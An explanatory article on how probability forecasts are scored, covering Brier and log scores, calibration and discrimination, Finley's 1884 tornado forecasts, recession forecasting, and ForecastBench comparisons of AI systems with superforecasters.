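# Reporting forecast accuracy: per event or as a single score

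## How are probability forecasts scored?

A probability forecast states how likely an event is as a number between 0 and 1, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 10% chance that an AI system reaches a given benchmark score by December. Weather services issue such forecasts daily, and websites such as Good Judgment Open and Metaculus collect them from volunteers on politics, science and technology. On these sites, a question is a forecastable event or quantity with written rules for deciding the answer. The question resolves once the outcome is clear, and nobody can grade the forecast before then. Grading is awkward because a 70% forecast of rain is neither simply right nor simply wrong when it rains.

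Suppose a forecaster wants to publish her record on 100 resolved questions. She could publish an aggregate score, which is the average of her scores on all 100. She could publish a per-event report, which is a table of the forecast, outcome and score for every question. Or she could publish a misses-only list, which includes only events that happened although she gave them a low probability (below 20%, for instance).

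A per-event report contains more information than a misses-only list, though the two are easy to confuse because both go event by event. Anyone with the full report can compute the average score or pick out the misses at any threshold, but nobody can rebuild the report from the average or the list. Suppose a forecaster gave a 10% probability to 30 events and three of them happened, which is exactly the rate she stated. Her misses-only list would show three apparent blunders and omit the 27 events for which a low probability was sensible. It would also omit her false alarms, the events she thought likely that never happened. When forecasts are chosen by their outcome so that only disasters count, always predicting disaster looks best. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem under that name.

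### What one surprising event proves

A single event can prove a probability forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0 or 1, because any other probability allows for both outcomes. A forecaster who correctly gives 10% to each of ten independent events still has a 65% chance of seeing at least one happen. When a 10% event does happen, it counts against her, but how much depends on the probabilities her rivals gave it.

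The standard measure for comparing two forecasters is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the other gave it. Suppose a forecaster gave a 10% probability to an event that then happened. If a rival said 60%, the ratio is 6 to 1 in the rival's favour. A reader who was sure that one of the two had the right probability, and thought each equally likely to have it, should now put about 86% on the rival. A reader who started at 10 to 1 in the forecaster's favour, perhaps because of her long record, should still prefer her at 10 to 6. If every rival also said 10%, the event gives no reason to prefer any of them. If the rival said 2%, the outcome favours the forecaster by 5 to 1, even though she too thought the event unlikely.

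### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. Write p for the forecast probability and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happened and y = 0 if it did not. The two most common rules are:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −ln(p) if the event happened, −ln(1 − p) if it did not

Lower is better for both scores, but some authors flip the sign of the log score, so the sign is worth checking. The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, while the log score has no upper limit. Four possible forecasts of an event that happens would score as follows.

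| Forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.960 | 3.91 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.11 |

Lowering the forecast from 10% to 2% raises the Brier score by less than a fifth, because both forecasts are already close to the maximum penalty of 1, but it raises the log score by 70%. A forecast of 0.1% would have a Brier score of 0.998 and a log score of 6.91, and a forecast of zero would have a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log score.

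The gap of 1.61 between the log scores for 2% and 10% is the logarithm of 5, the likelihood ratio from the example above. In general, the difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them, so summing the differences over independent questions gives the total evidence for one forecaster against the other. Lerch and colleagues point out that this is why the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about the most powerful way to test one hypothesis against another, supports comparisons that use the plain log score.

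Infinite penalties do occur in real records. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) compared four sets of day-ahead forecasts of solar flares from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a mean Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than Trinity College Dublin's 0.193. But the Korean agency's log score was infinite, compared with Dublin's 0.587, because it had at least once given zero probability to what then happened. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom they quote, objected that the log score treats such an error as "an unforgivable sin", a value judgement he found unacceptable. His objection is a good reason not to let one probability rounded down to zero ruin a whole record, but it is weaker for readers who worry about rare events with large consequences. For them, the difference between 2% and 0.1% may matter most, and it barely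 affects the Brier score.

Forecasting platforms also use different rules. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. They also note that two sound rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so more questions will not always settle a disagreement between rules. For forecasts of a quantity, such as a benchmark score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score by applying it at every threshold the quantity might fall below and integrating the results.

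### Why honesty pays under the Brier score

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), the meteorologist Glenn Brier complained that existing scoring systems tempted forecasters to study the formula instead of the weather. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to forecast anything other than what they believed. His original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, and readers of older work need to halve it to get the modern score. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19 (0.095 on the modern scale), while forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42 (0.21).

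The proof that his idea works is short. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. She expects the event to happen with probability q, at a penalty of (1 − p)², and to fail to happen with probability 1 − q, at a penalty of p². Her expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on what she reports. The term (p − q)² is zero when she reports her belief and positive otherwise, so only honest reporting gives her the best expected score. Statisticians call a rule proper if honest reporting is always among the best options, and strictly proper if it is always the only best one. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression*, a 2009 paper, uses the same squared gap to show that the Brier score is strictly proper. The penalty for slight dishonesty is mild, since shading a forecast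 by five percentage points worsens her expected score by 0.0025.

Average absolute error, |p − y|, looks like a natural alternative and fails the test. Its expected value is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p,

which is a straight line in p. If q is below one half the line slopes upwards, and the forecaster does best by reporting 0; if q is above one half she does best by reporting 1. Someone who believes 10% expects a penalty of 0.18 if she says so and 0.10 if she says "impossible". Under the Brier score the same exaggeration would raise her expected penalty from 0.09 to 0.10. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, give a general condition on the slopes of the penalties that a proper rule must meet, and both the Brier and log scores meet it while absolute error does not.

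They also prove that no proper rule of this additive kind can give every constant, unskilled forecast the same expected score. If 10% of events happen, for example, a person who always says 10% will average 0.09 on the Brier score and a person who always says 50% will average 0.25, though neither distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones.

Evaluations of AI forecasting systems sometimes also report accuracy, the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept it only as a sanity check, since forecasts of 51% and 99% earn the same credit. They also warn that even under a proper rule, a forecaster competing for a first-place prize may do better by staking many of her forecasts on one assumption, such as the result of an election. The proof above doesn't cover this case because it assumes that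 she wants the best expected score. The winner of a 2022 contest said he had arranged his answers to maximise his chance of winning.

### Calibration, discrimination and the decomposition

A good Brier score depends on two separate abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of the events a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the difference with a papal election among 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in 100 becomes pope, but has no discrimination. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration looks worse,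 since one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her forecast is more useful. Her mean Brier score is also better, at about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the uniform forecast.

The mean Brier score splits exactly into parts that correspond to these abilities, plus a part that depends only on the outcomes:

mean Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

Suppose a forecaster gave five questions a 10% probability and five others 70%.

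| Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Sum of Brier scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.85 |
| 70% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 1.25 |

The total is 2.10, so the mean Brier score is 0.21. We get its parts by comparing it with the scores of two imaginary forecasts on the same questions.

Four of the ten events happened, so the base rate is 40%. Forecasting 40% every time would have scored 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is the base-rate uncertainty. It would be largest, at 0.25, if half the events happened, and zero if all or none did. If we correct the forecaster's numbers after the fact, replacing each 10% with the observed 20% and each 70% with the observed 60%, the score is 0.20. Her discrimination is the improvement of these corrected forecasts over the constant 40%, or 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04. Her miscalibration is how much worse her original forecasts scored than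 the corrected ones, or 0.21 − 0.20 = 0.01. Her score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus base-rate uncertainty, or 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21.

With only two distinct forecasts, the grouping is obvious. When forecasts take many values, the analyst has to decide which ones to pool, and measures of calibration differ in how they pool them. Ten questions are also far too few to tell whether a miscalibration of 0.01 is due to chance.

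The solar flare record shows why the separate parts of the score are useful. Base-rate uncertainty was 0.211 for every agency, since all of them forecast the same days. The Korean agency was well calibrated (miscalibration 0.007) but discriminated poorly (0.035). Dublin discriminated better (0.052) but was badly calibrated (0.034). Their mean Brier scores were close, at 0.184 for the Korean agency and 0.193 for Dublin. The best relabelling of each agency's probabilities in hindsight would have cut Dublin's score to 0.159 but the Korean agency's only to 0.177. To do much better, the Korean agency would have needed forecasts that distinguished flare days from quiet days more sharply.

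### What the average discards

Even the decomposition doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low, because squaring removes the sign of the errors. In the same ten questions, 20% of the events in one group and 60% in the other happened. A forecaster who gave the two groups 10% and 50% would be too low on both, and one who gave them 30% and 70% would be too high on both. Both would get a Brier score of 0.21, with identical miscalibration and discrimination. If the questions asked whether AI systems would reach certain milestones, the first forecaster would have consistently underrated progress and the second consistently overrated it, but a reader who saw only their average scores could not tell which forecaster had underrated it. Their log scores, 0.619 and 0.611, are too close to help much.

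The average also doesn't show which questions went wrong. In the original set of ten, the single 10% event that happened accounts for 0.81 of the total penalty of 2.10, and the average would be the same if any of the other four 10% events had happened instead. The two 70% events that didn't happen account for another 0.98. A list of only the misses would include the 10% event but omit these two false alarms, although together they add more to the penalty.

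A plain average also gives every question the same weight, however important it is. Over 100 questions, even the worst possible Brier score on one question adds only 0.01 to the mean, whether the question concerned a minor product launch or a catastrophe. Skill at forecasting rare events has especially little effect. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and no skill on the others gets a mean Brier score of about 0.125. One with moderate skill on the even-odds questions and none on the rare ones gets a better score, about 0.10. Waghmare and Ziegel review proper scoring rules that put extra weight on the outcomes a user cares about most, but someone has to choose the weights, and readers who prefer different ones cannot recalculate the score without the individual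 forecasts.

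## What can an average score hide?

### Finley's tornado forecasts

From March to May 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States would favour tornadoes over the next several hours. He published the results that July, reporting accuracy generally above 95%. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools them into one table.

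| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could have done better by forecasting "no tornado" every time. Those forecasts would have required no knowledge of the weather and would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2%.

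He loses because accuracy gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed tornado. A warning therefore raises expected accuracy only if a tornado is more likely than not. Two other ratios measure these errors separately. The hit rate is the share of tornadoes that he forecast, which was 28 out of 51, or 55%. The rule's hit rate would have been zero. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no tornado followed, which was 72 out of 100.

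Tornadoes are rare, so a false-alarm ratio of 72% is better than it sounds. A tornado occurred on 28% of the occasions when Finley gave a warning, about 15 times the rate of 1.8% across all occasions. Some of his false alarms may also have been tornadoes that nobody reported, since Finley said that his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the territory.

Finley's warnings look even better as probabilities. Suppose he had said 28% wherever he gave a warning and 0.85% everywhere else, which are the frequencies in the table. His mean Brier score would have been 0.0153, compared with 0.0179 for someone who said 1.8% every time. So the judgements that lose to "no tornado" on accuracy would beat the base rate on the Brier score, although this version gives him the benefit of hindsight about the frequencies. The gap is only about 0.0025, and a reader who saw just the two averages might think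 it negligible, even though Finley picked out more than half of the tornadoes in advance and the base-rate forecaster picked out none.

Pooling the months hides something else. Murphy reprints Finley's results by period, and they allow the same comparison for each.

| Period | Warnings | Tornadoes forecast | Tornadoes not forecast | Finley's mistakes | Mistakes if he had never warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
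| March | 43 | 6 | 7 | 44 | 13 |
| April | 25 | 11 | 3 | 17 | 14 |
| May, 8-hour forecasts | 10 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| May, 16-hour forecasts | 22 | 3 | 7 | 26 | 10 |

In the 8-hour forecasts for May, Finley beat the rule even on accuracy. Ten warnings are too few to show that he had learned from March, but the overall figure of 96.6% hides the difference between the two months.

Within six months, three critics had proposed better measures. Gilbert took the hits as a share of all occasions when a tornado was either forecast or observed, after removing the 1.8 hits that Finley could have expected by chance, and got 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the rate of false alarms on tornado-free occasions (2.6%) from the hit rate (54.9%) and got 0.523. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle used a third formula and got 0.142. Always forecasting "no tornado" would score zero on both Gilbert's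 and Peirce's measures, so either one fixes the original fault. But the two measures give Finley different scores because they weight his false alarms differently. Doolittle doubted that the problem had a general answer, and wrote that for forecasts with three or more possible outcomes, "no single numerical expression can be a proper solution".

### The economists' record on recessions

Economists have a similar record with recessions, which are also rare. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examines growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It defines a recession as a year in which a country's output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases. The forecasts are the average predictions of private economists, published by Consensus Economics, and a recession counts as forecast if predicted growth was below zero.

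| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did about as well, forecasting six recessions by April of the year before. In that month, the private economists were right about whether growth would be positive or negative in 1,150 of 1,306 cases, or 88.1%. Never forecasting a recession would have been right in 88.3%, and Finley's critics had made the same kind of comparison with his forecasts. But Finley had a better hit rate than the economists, who forecast only 3% of recessions.

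Forecasters can have a small average error and still miss recessions badly. In *On the Accuracy and Efficiency of IMF Forecasts*, Genberg and Martinez (2014) examined forecasts for 86 countries from 1991 to 2011. Among forecasts made in the spring for the following year, the median error was 0.1 percentage points of growth for private economists and −0.02 for the IMF. In recession years it was −5.7 points for both, meaning that growth came in 5.7 points below the forecast. These large errors had little effect on the overall median because recessions made up only about 12% of the sample. The median is the middle error, so it would hardly change if the worst tenth of the errors doubled in size.

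Some averages leave out the worst years. Celasun, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts*, found little bias in the IMF's short-term forecasts for 2004 to 2017. For the typical advanced economy, forecasts made in the spring of the year before had a root mean squared error of about 1.8 percentage points. (This is the square root of the average squared error, so it is in the same units as growth.) But they left 2009 out of their main results because the global crisis made it so unusual. That year had 40 of the 153 recessions that An and colleagues list. Leaving it out makes sense for studying how the IMF could improve its routine forecasting, which was their aim, and they also reported the main results with 2009 included. But anyone judging how far to trust the forecasts in a crisis needs to see the errors for 2009, which the headline figures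 omit.

The count of recessions has faults too. A forecast of 0.1% growth and a forecast of 4% both count as failures if output then falls slightly. A growth forecast also isn't a probability. An economist who saw a 30% chance of recession could still have put her central forecast above zero, so the count can't show that forecasters thought the recessions unlikely. The average errors add the size of the failure. In April of the year before a recession, the private forecasts were too high by an average of 5.85 points, which is hard to explain as a near miss around zero. Economists did see some trouble coming, since by that October they had lowered their forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, but not by nearly enough.

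An and colleagues suggest several reasons. One is that economists may lose more reputation by wrongly predicting a recession than they gain by correctly predicting one. The researchers lean towards a lack of information as the explanation, partly because economists also underestimated booms. Still, grading economists by how often they correctly predict whether the economy will grow or shrink gives them a reason never to predict a recession.

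### Why skill on rare events earns so little

The Brier score is proper, so it gives forecasters no such reason to misstate their beliefs, but its average still gives little credit for skill at rare events. We can see why by separating the scores for the 50 even-odds questions and the 50 rare events in the earlier example from Paleka and colleagues. A forecaster who always gives the base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 on the even-odds questions and 0.0475 on the rare ones.

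| Forecaster | Even-odds questions | Rare events | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rates | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Has perfect foresight on the rare events | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Has some skill on the even-odds questions | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

Saying 5% every time already scores close to zero on the rare questions, so even perfect foresight can improve the score by no more than 0.0475 per question. Only two or three of the 50 rare events will happen, but those could be wars or bank failures. One forecaster predicted every one of them with certainty, while the other gave each the same 5% as the events that didn't happen. The second forecaster still has the better average, so she would rank higher on a benchmark that uses mean Brier score.

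A score of 0.15 takes a good deal of skill. She would get it if she could sort the even-odds questions into two equal groups, give 82% to one and 18% to the other, and be well calibrated on both. Forecasts of 72% and 28% would be enough to match perfect foresight on the rare events.

Paleka and colleagues make the stronger claim that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% events from 60% events. This is true only if "very rare" means rarer than about 1%. Telling 40% events from 60% events improves the Brier score by 0.01 per question, while perfect foresight on events with base rate b improves it by b(1 − b). The two gains are about equal at a base rate of 1%, but at 5% perfect foresight gains almost five times as much.

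The log score would narrow the gap in the original example. If the even-odds forecaster earns her 0.15 with forecasts of 82% and 18%, her mean log score is 0.338, while the forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events gets 0.347. The two are nearly tied, so the choice between two proper scoring rules matters about as much here as the difference in skill.

None of this makes the Brier average wrong, since the even-odds forecaster really has been more useful if every question matters equally.

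### The Brier Index

Most readers have no sense of whether a Brier score of 0.099 is good. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a benchmark called ForecastBench, ran into this problem when it compared AI systems with superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. In early 2026 the superforecasters led its table with a Brier score of 0.086, and the two best AI systems, from the companies Cassi AI and xAI, had 0.103. In Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, the institute's staff explained why they were replacing these numbers with the Brier Index:

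Brier Index = (1 − √mean Brier score) × 100%

The square root undoes the squaring in the Brier score, and subtracting from 1 makes higher numbers better. Perfect forecasts score 100%, and forecasting 50% every time scores 50%, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. The AI systems' Brier score of 0.103 has a square root of 0.321, so their index is 67.9%. The superforecasters' score of 0.086 has a square root of 0.293, which gives 70.7%. The published figure is 70.6% because 0.086 is rounded.

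An index of 70.6% is what someone would get by saying 70.6% for every event that happened and 29.4% for every event that did not. It does not mean that the superforecasters got 70.6% of the questions right. As Kučinskas and colleagues point out, a person who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time but has an index of only 51%. In the ten-question record used earlier to illustrate the decomposition, seven forecasts were on the right side, but the Brier score of 0.21 gives an index of 54%.

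The first version of their post claimed that the index was strictly proper because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. Two readers objected, and the institute withdrew the claim on 5 March 2026. Multiplying a proper score by a constant or adding a constant to it keeps it proper, but taking its square root may not. With a single question, the index is 1 minus the absolute error, which rewards forecasters for rounding their beliefs to 0 or 1.

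With two questions, a forecaster can still raise her expected index by exaggerating. Suppose she believes that each of two independent events has a 70% chance. If she reports 70% for both, her expected index is about 56%. If she reports 100% for both, it is about 61%. This incentive shrinks as the number of questions grows, because the mean Brier score and its square root then vary less. Kučinskas and colleagues calculate that with ten independent questions, the forecast that maximizes the expected index is already very close to the forecaster's true belief, and ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions. Many of those are correlated, which leaves somewhat more incentive to exaggerate than if they were independent, but a developer would still gain little by gaming the index.

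A more lasting drawback is that the index can't be divided among individual events. In a set of 100 questions, one with a Brier score of 0.81 always contributes 0.0081 to the mean Brier score. The index depends on the square root of that mean, so a question has no fixed contribution to it. For example, two questions with Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.81 have a mean of 0.41, which gives an index of 36%. Their separate indices are 90% and 10%, which average 50%. ForecastBench therefore takes the square root only after averaging. Averaging the separate indices instead would rank forecasters by absolute error, which could change the order.

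How much one bad forecast lowers the index also depends on the forecaster's other forecasts. Suppose one forecast in 100 goes from a Brier score of 0.01 to 0.81, which raises the mean by 0.008. The index falls from 80.0% to 78.1% for a strong forecaster whose mean was 0.04, but only from 50.0% to 49.2% for one whose mean was 0.25. A per-event report should therefore list the Brier score for each event and give the index only for the overall mean.

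The choice of scale can even change a projection. The institute had used a straight line through past results to project that AI systems would match the superforecasters in March 2027. The same method gave May 2027 when applied to the Brier Index, because a straight line on one scale is curved on the other.

### Adjusting for difficult questions

Changing the scale does not correct for differences between questions. Someone who gave a zero chance of a tornado on all of Finley's 2,803 occasions would have a Brier Index of 86.5%, far above the superforecasters' 70.6%, because tornadoes are rare. This problem is serious in ForecastBench because the superforecasters answered a fixed set of questions in 2024, and AI systems now answer different ones.

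Its remedy is difficulty adjustment. *Beyond Brier*, a preprint that analyses the benchmark's public data, describes the adjustment as a question fixed effect, a constant estimated for each question that measures how hard it was for everyone. The rest of the score is credited to the forecaster. Suppose Ann averages 0.05 on questions where a typical forecaster would average 0.08, and Ben averages 0.18 on questions where a typical forecaster would average 0.22. Ann has a much better raw score, but Ben ranks higher after adjustment because he beat the typical forecaster by 0.04, while Ann did so by only 0.03.

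The published 0.086 and 0.103 are adjusted scores of this kind. The method is much fairer than comparing raw averages, but it assumes that a hard question is harder by the same amount for everyone. That assumption may fail if, for example, AI systems find questions about long data series easy and people do not. A reader who had every forecast and outcome would also need the difficulty estimates to reproduce the published scores.

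A forecaster's index can change even when they make no new forecasts. In April 2026, the superforecasters had an index of 80.3 on the part of the benchmark that uses questions from forecasting websites. *The copier line*, a later analysis of those questions, reports an index of 75.6. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts and their adjusted score had not changed, but the reference point used to convert that score to the index had risen. Index values from different dates are therefore not comparable.

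The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in its latest standings, from July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. For the other systems it was between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to detect a difference does not prove that there is none. At about that time, *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, by Lightning Rod, a company with its own entry in the table, still listed the superforecasters first, with a score of 69.3. The institute warned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts grows less reliable over time and planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn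 2026.

### Whose questions go into the average?

ForecastBench combines two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from templates applied to data series such as share prices, interest rates and conflict counts. Market questions come from forecasting websites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The overall score weights the average for each kind equally.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in April 2026, objects to this mix. It argues that dataset questions suit AI systems because they have long histories and clear base rates, while decision-makers more often need forecasts about new situations with little data. Most of the questions resolved by then were also short-term. On market questions, the superforecasters led 80.3 to 75.8, a wider gap than on the overall score. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters in 2024 had many questions and little time,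 and worked alone rather than in teams, which have done best in forecasting research.

Good Judgment sells forecasts by professional superforecasters to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in the questions on which they do best. It could also choose how to express the difference between average scores. The gap of 4.5 index points corresponds to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059, and Good Judgment reports that the AI system's error was about 50% larger. Taking the square root of each score would have made it 23% larger.

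Academic researchers share this objection. Paleka and colleagues reproduce an inventory of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, 3,220 of which came from a single database of armed conflicts, and they doubt that good scores on such questions carry over to forecasting in general. The Forecasting Research Institute itself accepts that market questions are in some ways the better test of human-like forecasting. By July, however, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions as well. The superforecasters had lost the lead that Good Judgment had stressed, and reweighting the two kinds of question would no longer have put them ahead.

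Its criticism of copying has held up better. When the benchmark's managers included current market prices in the prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 mostly repeated them. Its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. *The copier line* calculates that someone who submitted only the market price would have an index of 70.93. Of the 527 entries it tested, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. An average score doesn't show whether a system copied a good forecast or made its own. A per-event report that listed the market price beside each forecast would make the copying obvious.

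The top score in a table of averages also doesn't show how many systems were tested. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster points out that if developers test enough systems, one of the systems will eventually beat the human score by chance.

### The case for an average

Despite these problems, a forecaster who publishes an average over every question has to include the dull ones. According to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page by an Australian weather research centre, some of Finley's districts had 100% accuracy for all three months. An admirer could have published only those districts, and a critic could have published only the 23 tornadoes he failed to forecast. Either list would have been accurate. A score that covers every question, under a scoring rule chosen in advance, prevents this kind of selection. Finley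 could still choose a flattering measure, but it was easy for Gilbert to check that measure against a simple rule.

Averaging errors over many years and comparing them with those of a baseline forecast also reveals faults that no single event would. Celasun and colleagues found that the IMF's growth forecasts for two to five years ahead were too optimistic on average. In up to half of the countries, the forecasts were less accurate than assuming that growth would continue at its recent average rate. A forecast half a point too high looks unremarkable in any one year, so no list of conspicuous failures would include it.

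Ranking is the third use, and for benchmarks it is usually the main one. Paleka and colleagues argue that absolute scores are hard to interpret because they depend so much on the questions, and that public benchmarks exist mainly to help users find out which system is better. Readers can't work that out by looking through two tables with hundreds of rows each, because each forecaster will have done better on some questions. An overall judgement needs a rule for trading off these differences, such as the mean Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule.

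## Did expert panels' scores show what they missed about AI?

### A near tie in the 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters and half were experts on related subjects. The institute called this the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament because it wanted to see whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds.

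Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then debated online in separate groups. Next, each group of superforecasters merged with a group of experts, debated again and submitted new forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's results to estimate future biological risks, describes these stages. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the process was meant to encourage both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

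The institute also wanted to know whether short-term accuracy could show whose long-run forecasts deserved more trust. Nobody can grade a forecast about human extinction by 2100 in time to use it. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that good short-term stand-ins for such outcomes are hard to find. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. (*The Returns to Science* counts only 59 questions, probably because it counts a question about several dates once.)

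The resolved questions included both yes-or-no events and quantities such as prices and test scores, and an error in dollars can't be averaged directly with a Brier score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, a summary of the accuracy report, gives the overall results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely accuracy varied. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. If accuracy followed a bell curve, a gain of that size would move a forecaster from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The difference was not statistically significant, even though the comparison used the experts' forecasts in their own fields.

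Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. But individual participants did not beat two rules that need no judgement, "no change" and "the current trend continues". Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat "no change", but none that it beat "the current trend continues".

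The institute attributes the success of these rules partly to the choice of questions. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of "no change" is hard to beat on such questions because it is usually right, as "no tornado" was for Finley. The result therefore shows little about how well the participants forecast a subject that changed a great deal, as AI did.

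### The AI outcomes

The institute's summary gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI outcomes. Three are benchmark scores: MATH, competition mathematics problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects; and QuALITY, questions about long passages of text. The fourth is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard that AI systems reached in July 2025.

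| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts gave every outcome a higher probability than the superforecasters did, but they too thought Olympiad gold by 2025 very unlikely. A misses-only list with a threshold of 20% would include three of these outcomes for the superforecasters and one for the experts. The superforecasters' QuALITY forecast would be left off the list by a tenth of a percentage point.

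The benchmark figures are less damning than they look. A benchmark score is a quantity, so each probability is presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the one achieved. For a calibrated forecaster, such probabilities would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and a figure near 50% would mean the result was close to the middle of the forecaster's expectations. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY was therefore hardly an error. A calibrated forecaster should be as surprised as the superforecasters were on MMLU, at 7.2%, on about one question in 14. However, all four results came in above the middle of the groups' expectations, which does count against both groups.

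The Olympiad forecast was a worse miss, but participants were forecasting the year in which an AI would win gold. Someone who expected it in 2030 and someone who thought it would never happen could therefore both have given 2025 a very low probability.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks in another contest from 2021 to 2023, and both AI experts and superforecasters again underestimated progress on MATH and similar benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the superforecasters, who worked through the forecasting company Hypermind, were furthest off. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself made the best-calibrated forecasts. These results make it less likely that the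 2022 tournament just recruited an unlucky group of superforecasters. But both contests included MATH, so their results partly reflect the same unexpected progress.

### How an average absorbs the Olympiad miss

A hypothetical calculation, not the institute's own scoring, shows how little the Olympiad miss can affect an average. Suppose all 38 resolved questions had been yes-or-no questions, and both groups had a Brier score of 0.05 on each of the 37 besides the Olympiad question.

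| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Brier score on that question | 0.955 | 0.835 |
| Mean Brier score on all 38 | 0.074 | 0.071 |

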